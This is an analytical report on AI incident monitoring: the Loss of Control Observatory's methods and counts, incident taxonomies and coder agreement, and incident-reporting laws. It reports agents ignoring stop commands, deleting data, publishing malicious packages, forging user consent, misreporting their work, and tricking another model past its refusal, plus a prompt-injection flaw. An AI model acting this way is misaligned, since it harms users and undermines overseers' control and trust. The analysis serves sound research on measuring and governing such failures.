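1. **Search.** They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word associated with scheming or alarm. The search terms included "sandbagging", "glitch", "rogue" and "yikes".
2. **Rough filter.** A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept doubtful ones, which left 183,420.
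3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions told it to mark down ordinary errors, jokes and deliberate misuse by the user. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. **Merging.** Software grouped posts about the same event, and a further review corrected the largest groups. This left 698 incidents. One of them, an agent's deletion of a user's emails, had produced 112 posts.

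An incident scores 5 if a transcript or screenshot shows apparent misalignment or covertness and a mundane explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or the post's credibility is in some doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 per cent) scored 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, the level meant to concern a sceptical expert, and none scored 9.

To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the agreement between Opus 4.6's scores and their combined scores was 0.77. This suggests that the model applies the scale about as consistently as a person does. It doesn't show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine, because the researchers picked the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour. Estimating that number would require investigating a random sample of the incidents themselves.

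The merging step missed some duplicates. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the review split them into five incidents. Two of the posts describe the deletion of a production database, two describe the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth rounds up destructive actions by several companies' agents. In each pair, the later post is labelled as a later or follow-up report. One of the database posts mentions more than 1,200 executive records and a code freeze, which matches Jason Lemkin's case from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The series therefore seems to date an incident by when someone posted about it. A few duplicates make little difference to a total of 698, but an old story that people start sharing again can look like a new event.

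### The counts so far

Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) reports newer figures that CLTR published on 28 August 2026. The table compares them with the earlier figures and includes daily rates because the periods differ in length.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
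| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The count nearly doubled from June to July, but that increase is a poor guide to the trend since the spring. The count had fallen by June, and July's daily rate was about the same as in February and March. The record daily rate came in the 30 days to 7 August, when it was about 8 per cent above the previous peak of 10.5 incidents a day in March.

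Sina's headline gives 1,664 incidents as the total for 2026, but the article's text says only that this many had been identified by 9 August. The data begin in October 2025, so the total may include incidents from that year. CLTR does not appear to have published a later monthly count by early December.

### Would the logged cases count as loss of control?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a catastrophic loss of control as one where "regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible", and they report finding no such incidents. Three of the more serious cases in their log fall far short of that standard.

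The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Its owner later released its instructions, which included nothing like this. The agent went well beyond what its owner intended, but the account contains no evidence that the owner tried to stop it and failed.

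In the email case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of messages and ignored several commands to stop, so for a time the user could not stop it by ordinary means. This counts as a loss of control if the EU Code is read as requiring the loss of only one ability. It does not meet the strict test, because the agent later answered the user's questions about what it had done, and the user could presumably have cut off its access to the mailbox.

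The third case comes closest. A coding agent obtained a user's credentials and published malicious packages in a live public software registry. It carried on when told to stop, and the user could not remove the packages because the agent had caused login problems. The user had lost control of both the agent and the result, though the registry's operators could presumably still delete the packages. The post describing the case had no transcript, which means a score of 0 under the scoring instructions, but the researchers accepted it because it appeared to show a genuine email exchange with a security expert.

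The press often made stronger or different claims. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) refers to systems "escaping users' control", and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of news about AI, says that they "escaped user control". But the logged cases also include an agent claiming to have saved a file when it hadn't, and that agent had not escaped its user's control. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) uses more careful wording below its headline, where it describes "reports of AI systems behaving against users' intentions".

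TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) called the first 698 incidents "cases of AI misuse", although the scoring instructions exclude misuse by users. PhoneArena (2026) wrote that "UK regulators" were calling for emergency measures, but CLTR is a think tank. According to The News International, the Observatory was asking AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents.

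CLTR itself has made more modest claims, saying in August that most recorded incidents had not caused major harm. But it chose the name "Loss of Control Observatory", so it is partly responsible for headlines that treat every entry as a loss of control.

It would help if the Observatory published its monthly counts by severity. It already gives each post a separate score for harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, grades events by severity and puts three of that summer's breaches of real systems at Level 2 of its scale. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that the share of cases with more serious consequences has grown, which would matter more than the total if the underlying numbers were available.

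### What else could raise the count

An unwanted action enters the log only if a user notices it, posts evidence on X, and the filters accept the post. The expected count is therefore roughly:

incidents = tasks given to AI × chance of the behaviour × chance that the user notices × chance that they post evidence × chance that the filters accept it

If any of these doubles, the count doubles too. Suppose people gave agents one million tasks in June and two million in July. The count rose from 158 to 306, but the rate would have fallen from 158 to 153 per million tasks.

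Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested whether incidents rose simply because people were talking more about AI misbehaving. That probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the rough filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. The increase in incidents remained statistically significant after they controlled for both.

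Wider use of agents might explain the rise in reported incidents. Several coding agents came out during the period studied, as did OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. A chatbot can give a false answer, but an agent can also delete a database, and users can post convincing screenshots of its log. A shift from chatbots to agents would therefore increase the share of complaints that pass the threshold, even if no model had become more likely to disobey. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' tendencies.

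News coverage could have had a similar effect in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their test breaches late that month, and users who had read about the breaches may have been quicker to take a screenshot when an agent ignored their instructions. According to InternetUA, the Observatory says its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems publicly.

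Changes in the method could also raise the count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest adding Reddit and GitHub as sources, which would probably increase the total immediately. A new scoring model or a revised definition of "scheming-related" could do the same, so comparing counts over a long period requires either a fixed method or a period in which the old and new methods run side by side.

To turn the count into a rate, the Observatory would need to know how many tasks people gave each model each month. For disobedience, a better denominator would be the number of tasks in which an agent met a prohibition or a blocked action, because an agent can disobey only in those tasks. AI companies hold much of this information. They could also search a random sample of sessions for the same behaviours, so that the results would not depend on what users notice and post.

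The count has some uses even without a denominator. It shows that some behaviours seen in laboratory tests also happen in ordinary use. A sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, even if the cause is a popular new product. And if unwanted deletions double because twice as many people use agents, twice as many people still lose their files. The researchers compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a problem that trials missed, though they aren't enough on their own to calculate a drug's risk.

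### "Scheming", "lying" and "deceiving"

The log often describes AI systems in human terms: agents "pretended", "admitted" and, in one case, kept up a story for seven hours before "confessing to the deception". Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised this kind of language in *Lessons from a Chimp*, before the Observatory was set up. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, which later funded the Observatory.

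"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. In a well-known example, the chimpanzee Washoe reportedly made the signs for "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The anecdote alone can't establish whether she invented a name for the swan or named the water and then the bird.

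Many of the Observatory's cases have the same problem. In one, Claude was preparing to publish a website and wrote a message in the conversation telling itself to go ahead. It then published the site, deleting files in the process, and when the user objected, it claimed the user had written the message. CLTR's August examples include similar cases of agents inserting user messages to simulate consent.

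This can be a mistake, even though it looks like forgery followed by a lie. A language model works by continuing a text, so it can run past the end of its own turn and write the user's next message. If it later treats that message as the user's, its claim is a mistake. The scoring instructions tell Opus 4.6 to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but a screenshot may not contain enough information to tell a mistake from a lie.

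Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept several criticisms of laboratory research on scheming, including that experiments may push models towards bad behaviour. They reply that their cases come from ordinary use, not from situations designed to provoke such behaviour. This answers the complaint about artificial tests, but it makes the reliance on anecdotes worse, because the Observatory cannot repeat its cases as a laboratory can repeat a test. They also say that the more severe harms in their data, such as deleted databases, may have come from misunderstood instructions, and that scheming is hard to prove in any single incident. Common Dreams nevertheless reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming".

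A more general defence of these words is that researchers can define them by behaviour, without claiming anything about what a machine experiences. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, scores each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases involve both. Separate scores prevent readers from mistaking open disobedience for hidden disobedience, although "knowingly" still refers to a mental state. UK AISI is more cautious with the word "cheating", which it uses "without necessarily implying deceptive intent".

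The defence is strongest when the word helps predict what a system will do next. If Claude forges approvals, it should write false user messages mainly when it needs permission, whereas if it merely runs past the end of its turn, it should also write them when nothing depends on them. Anyone with access to the model could test this by rerunning the session with and without the approval rule. Anthropic ran a similar test when it compared Mythos 5's ordinary answers with its supposedly private ones, and the comparison gives "misreporting" some support that no single transcript could provide.

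By this standard, "the agent ignored an instruction" and "the agent gave a false report" are well supported wherever the transcript is complete. "Deceived" is reasonable in a few cases where the order of events supports it. For example, after Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, Claude Code falsely presented the request as an accessibility aid for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. The user wanted the transcript, so Claude Code deceived another AI system on the user's behalf. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also used "deception" in its headline to describe agents in the UK tests that had contacted real people with malicious files. There too, the word mainly describes what agents did to outsiders, which is different from hiding their actions from the people in charge.

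"Lied" needs more evidence, because a liar must have information that contradicts the statement. Gemini's written reasoning provides some evidence of this in another case, where Gemini planned to hide that it had used stored information about a user and then told the user that it had made a logical inference. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. An agent's later "confession" is even weaker evidence, since the agent may just be agreeing with an angry user.

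"Scheming" is the least suitable label for the log as a whole, because an incident need not involve concealment to be included. The method is also bad at finding successful scheming, since users can post only about deception they have noticed. Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026) that the ability to detect loss of control had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If models became better at concealment, the Observatory's count could fall while the problem grew.

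## Incident databases: how taxonomies classify one event

The Loss of Control Observatory groups very different events under one name. Other projects sort incidents using a taxonomy, whose categories may describe causes, harms or both. Researchers call the people or programs that do the sorting *coders*.

The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents. It also reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so a fairly small group determines much of what the database contains.

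The slides in NIST's *AI Incident Database* explain the choice of the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" leave out intended harms, "hazard" and "threat" don't describe events, and "misuse" and "crash" are too specific. Coders still use several of these words as categories when they classify the incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taxonomies that record why an incident happened from those that record what harm it did.

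### Taxonomies of cause

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built a collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Their causal taxonomy has three fields:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interactions between the two as well as unclear cases.
- **Intent:** intentional if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it is an unexpected one, and "other" if the source doesn't specify.
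- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or "other".

This definition of intent is broader than the ordinary one, because people can expect an outcome without wanting it. Under this definition, a company that releases a product knowing that some users will abuse it has intentionally caused the abuse.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a more technical scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). A coder records the system's goal, such as translation, then its method, such as a type of neural network, and then the technical causes of the failure. News reports nearly always include the goal but seldom the technical cause, so the coder infers what is missing from earlier incidents with the same goal and from expert knowledge, and marks each label "known" or "potential".

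In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only "potential", and coders gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes. The "potential" labels show readers how much of a classification is inference. But Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the scheme fits misuse badly. When someone makes a fake video of a politician, the software may have worked as designed, leaving no technical failure for a coder to find.

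Neither scheme was designed for agents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on methods that investigators in fields such as aviation use to study human error. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- **System factors** are features that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, meaning the code that connects the model to users and tools.
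- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it received.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which comes just before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour and don't assume the agent has a human-like mind. They admit that their categories overlap. For example, the reward an agent receives in training is part of the system but also defines the task. They advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a remedy.

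### Taxonomies of harm

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed the harm framework that the AI Incident Database uses. The framework requires that someone or something experienced a harm directly linked to an AI system, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. *Tangible* harm requires observable injury, loss or damage. *Intangible* harm, such as an insult to a group's dignity, usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Coders also distinguish harm that happened from near misses and from "issues", which are harms that may yet occur.

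Slattery and colleagues have a second taxonomy, which sorts risks into seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

This taxonomy sorts events partly by harm and partly by cause, although Sidhu and colleagues class it as a taxonomy of harm. The category "Malicious actors and misuse" identifies who caused a harm, and the seventh domain covers defects in the system, including misalignment, so a coder still has to decide on a cause.

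The domains also overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. A coder could put Grok's sexualised images under misuse, where one of the 24 subdomains mentions humiliating or sexual imagery. Images that showed children could equally go under toxicity, where another subdomain mentions child sexual abuse material.

### Broader groups of risk

Two influential schemes sort risks in general into a few broad groups. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has four. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets a system to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In *mistakes*, the system causes harm without knowing it. *Structural risks* arise from interactions between many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault.

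Whether a failure counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what the system knew. In July, Anthropic reported that the models in its test breaches had mistaken real targets for simulated ones, which would make the breaches mistakes. In September, it reported that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real, which would be much closer to misalignment.

The International AI Safety Report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its 2025 edition lists loss of control, reliability problems and bias under malfunctions. That group makes more sense as unintended harm from a system's behaviour, since "malfunction" here must cover more than departures from design.

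This placement groups the most extreme outcome in the literature with a chatbot's wrong answer. It also leaves no obvious category for the deliberate release of an AI system that nobody can stop, which would be both malicious use and a loss of control.

### The PocketOS deletion under each scheme

A Cursor coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's live database is a good test case because its main facts are public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* describes a task in the testing environment and a "broadly scoped" token. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, describes the agent as having "mistakenly" deleted the database but also refers to its "autonomous decision" to do so. Someone classifying the event from that entry alone could justify very different labels.

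The table gives one reasonable classification under each scheme, with the alternatives that another careful coder might choose.

| Scheme and field | Reasonable label | What another careful coder might choose |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal: entity | AI | Human, because people stored the token and designed the deletion command; or other, for an interaction |
| MIT causal: intent | Unintentional | Intentional, because the command was expected to delete something |
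| MIT causal: timing | After deployment | Little room for disagreement |
| MIT domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Privacy and security, because of the token; or human-computer interaction, because of overreliance |
| MIT subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals |
| GMF: goal | Known: software development | A narrower goal, such as repairing login credentials |
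| GMF: method | Known: large language model | The same, plus the software that let the model use tools |
| GMF: technical failure | Potential: wrong inference about what the command would delete | Excessive access, as well or instead |
| CSET harm | Tangible harm that happened: financial loss | Property damage, if data counts as property; or no lasting loss of data, because Railway recovered it |
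| Google DeepMind | Mistake | Misalignment, if the agent knew that nobody wanted the deletion |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Little room for disagreement |
| Ezell and colleagues | Contextual: excessive tool access; cognitive: error of understanding | Cognitive: error of decision-making, because the agent did not check first |

The disagreement over intent comes from the definition, which does not specify whose goal counts or which outcome. If the agent's later account is true, it expected to delete a storage volume but not the company's live data. Coders will then choose "intentional" if they classify the action and "unintentional" if they classify the loss. If the company's goal is the one that counts, both the deletion and the loss were unexpected. The agent's later explanations are weak evidence, so asking it would not settle the matter.

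The entity field is hard to fill in because several causes acted together: the agent's command, the token's broad permissions and Railway's immediate deletion. "Other" is the most accurate label if it means an interaction of causes, but it also covers cases where nobody knows the cause. About 21 per cent of the coded risks in Slattery and colleagues' collection have this label.

Some researchers avoid this problem by requiring coders to choose the cause closest to the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to 1,331 incidents involving children. In one, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The paper codes this as a reliability failure, although it attributes the severity to the school's procedure, which had no human check before the police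 response. The rule makes coding more consistent, but it can hide the cause that would be easiest to fix. For PocketOS, coders would record the agent's command and leave out the token.

The subdomains can overlap. An agent that misjudged a command fits "Lack of capability or robustness", and misaligned behaviour fits the subdomain on conflicting goals. Under the broad usage that Anthropic adopted in September, an unwanted action is enough for misalignment, so a coder could defend either subdomain. The International AI Safety Report puts both explanations under "malfunction", which avoids the dispute but gives an engineer almost no information about what to repair.

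Better evidence would settle some of these disagreements. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep records of an agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions, and to document the system and its tools. If PocketOS's agent wrote before the deletion that the volume belonged to the testing environment, that would support an error of understanding. If it wrote that the volume might be live and then deleted it anyway, the error would be one of decision-making, and "misalignment" would become more plausible. Even these records might not be conclusive, since written reasoning can be misleading.

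Public databases rarely contain such records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private information. The public evidence doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied. The scaffolding also failed to filter the email, but its design is not public either.

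### How closely coders agree

Researchers can test a taxonomy by asking several people to classify the same incidents separately. Few have done so, and their samples are small:

- Jiao and colleagues compared two coders on a random sample of their incidents.
- MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts classified incidents from the AI Incident Database.
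- Mengesha and colleagues asked three or four people whether each incident matched a precise question, such as whether a self-driving car had caused injury or damage.
- *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents with three coders.
- *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) compared its author's labels with those of an outside engineer, using six classes of failure.

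| Study | Incidents | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | 150 | Type of harm | 0.73 |
| | | Type of failure | 0.67 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 10 | Severity of harm | 0.31 |
| | | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 0.56 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Not stated | Match with a question on self-driving cars | 0.56 |
| | | Match with a question on chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 |
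| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | 5 | Open-ended tags | 0.71 |
| *Evaluation Blindness* | 20 | Class of failure | 1.00 |

On most of these measures, 0 again means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure for *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* is the average overlap between coders' tags. It is not corrected for chance, so it looks better than it would on the other scales. Jiao and colleagues cite a convention that only values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and they treat their own findings about causes as provisional.

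Their coders agreed least where the categories were disputed, such as at the boundary between improper use and malicious use, which depends on what a user meant to do. Harms are not always easier to classify than causes, although their results might suggest that they are. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the fields for harm produced the most disagreement, partly because two of the coders knew less about the subject than the third. The MIT figure for severity is also the lowest in the table.

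The perfect score in *Evaluation Blindness* measures agreement, not accuracy. In two incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations. Both coders recognised that the mechanism was hallucination but classified the incidents by their consequence, legal liability. Anyone who used these labels to count hallucinations would miss both incidents.

There appear to be no figures for how often people agree when they classify incidents with the GMF or CSET taxonomies, or with the Google DeepMind or International AI Safety Report groups. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not formally tested whether independent users can apply their taxonomies reliably. The MIT pilot compared its two experts' labels for cause and domain, but it covered only ten incidents, so changing one label moves the domain agreement score by ten percentage points.

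Someone could calculate a rate of agreement for CSET's taxonomy, because two people classify each incident independently and the AI Incident Database has a separate page for at least one annotator's labels (*CSETv1_Annotator-1*). Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between coders but did not remove them, partly because coders' cultural and personal backgrounds differ.

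### How much each taxonomy covers

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. In 2024, when the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, 214 (at most 29 per cent) had CSET classifications and 188 (at most 25 per cent) had GMF ones, according to Paeth and colleagues. The database has since roughly doubled. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions from May to July, which took the numbering to 1618.

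Sidhu and colleagues write that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database. This seems true of human coding, but the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* reports that a language model has classified all the incidents using MIT's taxonomies and a severity scale derived from CSET's. The results appear on MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

The tracker's wide coverage is useful only if the model classifies incidents well. In the MIT pilot, the two experts discussed their disagreements until they had a consensus label for each item. The researchers then compared eight models' labels with the consensus. Several models matched or exceeded the "human baseline" on severity, cause and domain. On EU risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict.

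The human baseline is too easy to beat, however, because it measures how often the experts agreed with each other, while the models' scores measure agreement with the consensus. Suppose two experts agree on six of ten incidents, and each persuades the other on two of the remaining four. Each expert's original labels then match the consensus on eight incidents. A model that matches it on seven would exceed the baseline of six but still do worse than either expert. Since the experts helped set the consensus, a third person's labels would be a fairer comparison.

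The researchers studied the models' errors and revised their instructions on EU risk levels. With the new instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies, but it was tested on the same ten incidents that the researchers had used to make the revisions. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in 94 per cent of repeated classifications, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5.

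Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating the model as one more coder. On whether an incident fully matched a question, an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with people at 0.69 for self-driving cars and 0.81 for chatbots, in both cases more than people agreed with one another. But when the task was only to identify whether the relevant harm had occurred in the self-driving cases, the model scored 0.51 and people scored 0.80. The researchers describe the test as a sanity check because it had so few coders.

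### Different questions and comparable counts

The AI Incident Database deliberately hosts several taxonomies. Its article *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* argues that reasonable people will have good grounds for classifying an incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues agree that this variety can be useful, because each taxonomy helps answer a different question. For PocketOS, an insurer could use CSET's category of financial loss, while an engineer would learn more from Ezell and colleagues' finding of excessive access. These two labels can coexist, but conflicts between legal definitions cause practical trouble because those definitions determine what a company must do.

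This is a good argument for keeping several labels on one incident, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a type of incident is becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 29 gave the highest possible rating to the need for better ways to estimate how types of incident change over time.

Counts from different taxonomies can't show how much deliberate harm has grown as a share of reported incidents. In an early set of 100 classifications, the AI Incident Database listed 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and 4 as "deliberate or expected". The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* later classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional. The share may well have grown, since the most common purpose of the systems in the later data was making deepfake videos. But the two figures also come from different definitions, coders and sets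 of incidents. Someone would have to classify the same incidents under both schemes to find out how much of the rise is real.

Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. When the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, the OECD's monitor, which collects news articles automatically, held 9,218. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about an old event can become a new entry. A single entry can cover one death or thousands of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues' model identified 12 incidents from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated that these represented 10,014 to 110,025 conversations.

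Editors' choices also affect the totals. At least a dozen of the 148 incidents Atherton lists concern Kosovo, because he had gone back through local news there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Mengesha and colleagues propose counting the incidents that fit a narrow question, instead of all the entries in a broad category. The question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts and over what period. They then estimate exposure separately. For example, reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven grew faster, so by their estimate the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The number of entries under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" can't be converted into such a rate, because nobody knows what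 to divide it by.

A similar question for the PocketOS case might be: "Among companies that give coding agents access to live systems, how many lose live data each year because an agent deleted it without being asked?" Coders could count the PocketOS case without deciding whether the agent made a mistake or was misaligned, or whether PocketOS, Cursor or Railway was most at fault. They would count the Replit deletion too. Amazon's Kiro would still be a difficult case, because the reports describe a deleted environment rather than lost data, and the engineers had reportedly let the agent choose its own solution.

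## Laws on incident reporting: how a definition decides what is reported

A company has a legal duty to report an AI incident to a government only if the incident meets the definition in the law. In 2026, AI models under test broke into real systems, which alarmed governments in Europe and the United States. Yet *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported in late November that no such breach had clearly met the definition in US state law.

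### The definitions

The OECD's definitions are the broadest. An *AI incident* occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an *AI hazard* when it could plausibly do so. The OECD published both definitions in 2024 and, as Sidhu and colleagues note, kept the one for incidents in its 2025 reporting framework. Neither definition creates a duty to report. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article, describes them as common reference points and leaves each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

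The EU's AI Act does create a duty. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, calls an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" a *serious incident* if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
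- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two groups of companies have to report serious incidents. One is providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. Under Article 73, they have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), these periods start when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but the EU has since amended the Act, so the date may have changed.

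The other group consists of companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report *critical safety incidents*. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the definition's four limbs, as lawyers call the alternatives in a definition:

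- **Weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control.** Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
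- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law both use California's definition and take effect at the start of 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied safety incidents to a threshold of critical harm, which was death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

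| Definition | Does it need actual harm? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Yes | None, because it creates no duty |
| OECD: AI hazard | No | None, because it creates no duty |
| EU: serious incident, high-risk systems | Yes | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the outcome |
| EU: serious incident, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, on the Act's wording; the Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay |
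| California: critical safety incident | Yes for three limbs, no for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York and Illinois: critical safety incident | The same as California | 72 hours |

### What turns on single words

If the EU definition covered only a "malfunctioning", a company could argue that a model that attacked a real server had not malfunctioned, because it had behaved as its training had led it to. The word "incident" makes this argument much weaker, because an incident need not involve a malfunction. But the EU defined a serious incident as a kind of incident without defining "incident" itself.

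The OECD's wording is clearer. "Use" covers harm from a system that does what its user asks, such as the sexualised images people requested from Grok, and "development" covers harm during tests before release. California's definition has no equivalent of "use", so a person's misuse of a working model would normally be reportable only if it led to a catastrophe.

The OECD and the EU both use the words "directly or indirectly", which matter when an event has several causes. Anthropic called a configuration error the "proximate cause" of its models' break-ins. If a definition covered only direct causes, a company might argue that the error had caused the harm and the model had not. Adding "indirectly" rules out that argument. California's incident definition uses "results in" and "causing" instead. The state's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model caused in combination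 with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm.

The phrase "could plausibly lead to" makes the OECD's definition of a hazard very broad. An agent with permission to delete the only copy of a customer's files is a hazard, and many companies probably have one. A law that required reports of every hazard would therefore need a threshold of severity, and the OECD has proposed a separate category of "serious AI hazard". The EU definition has no equivalent of a hazard, so it excludes near misses. The nearest equivalent in California's definition is "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is far more demanding. An event that could plausibly have destroyed one company's data would be a hazard under the OECD's definition but would not come close to meeting California's requirement.

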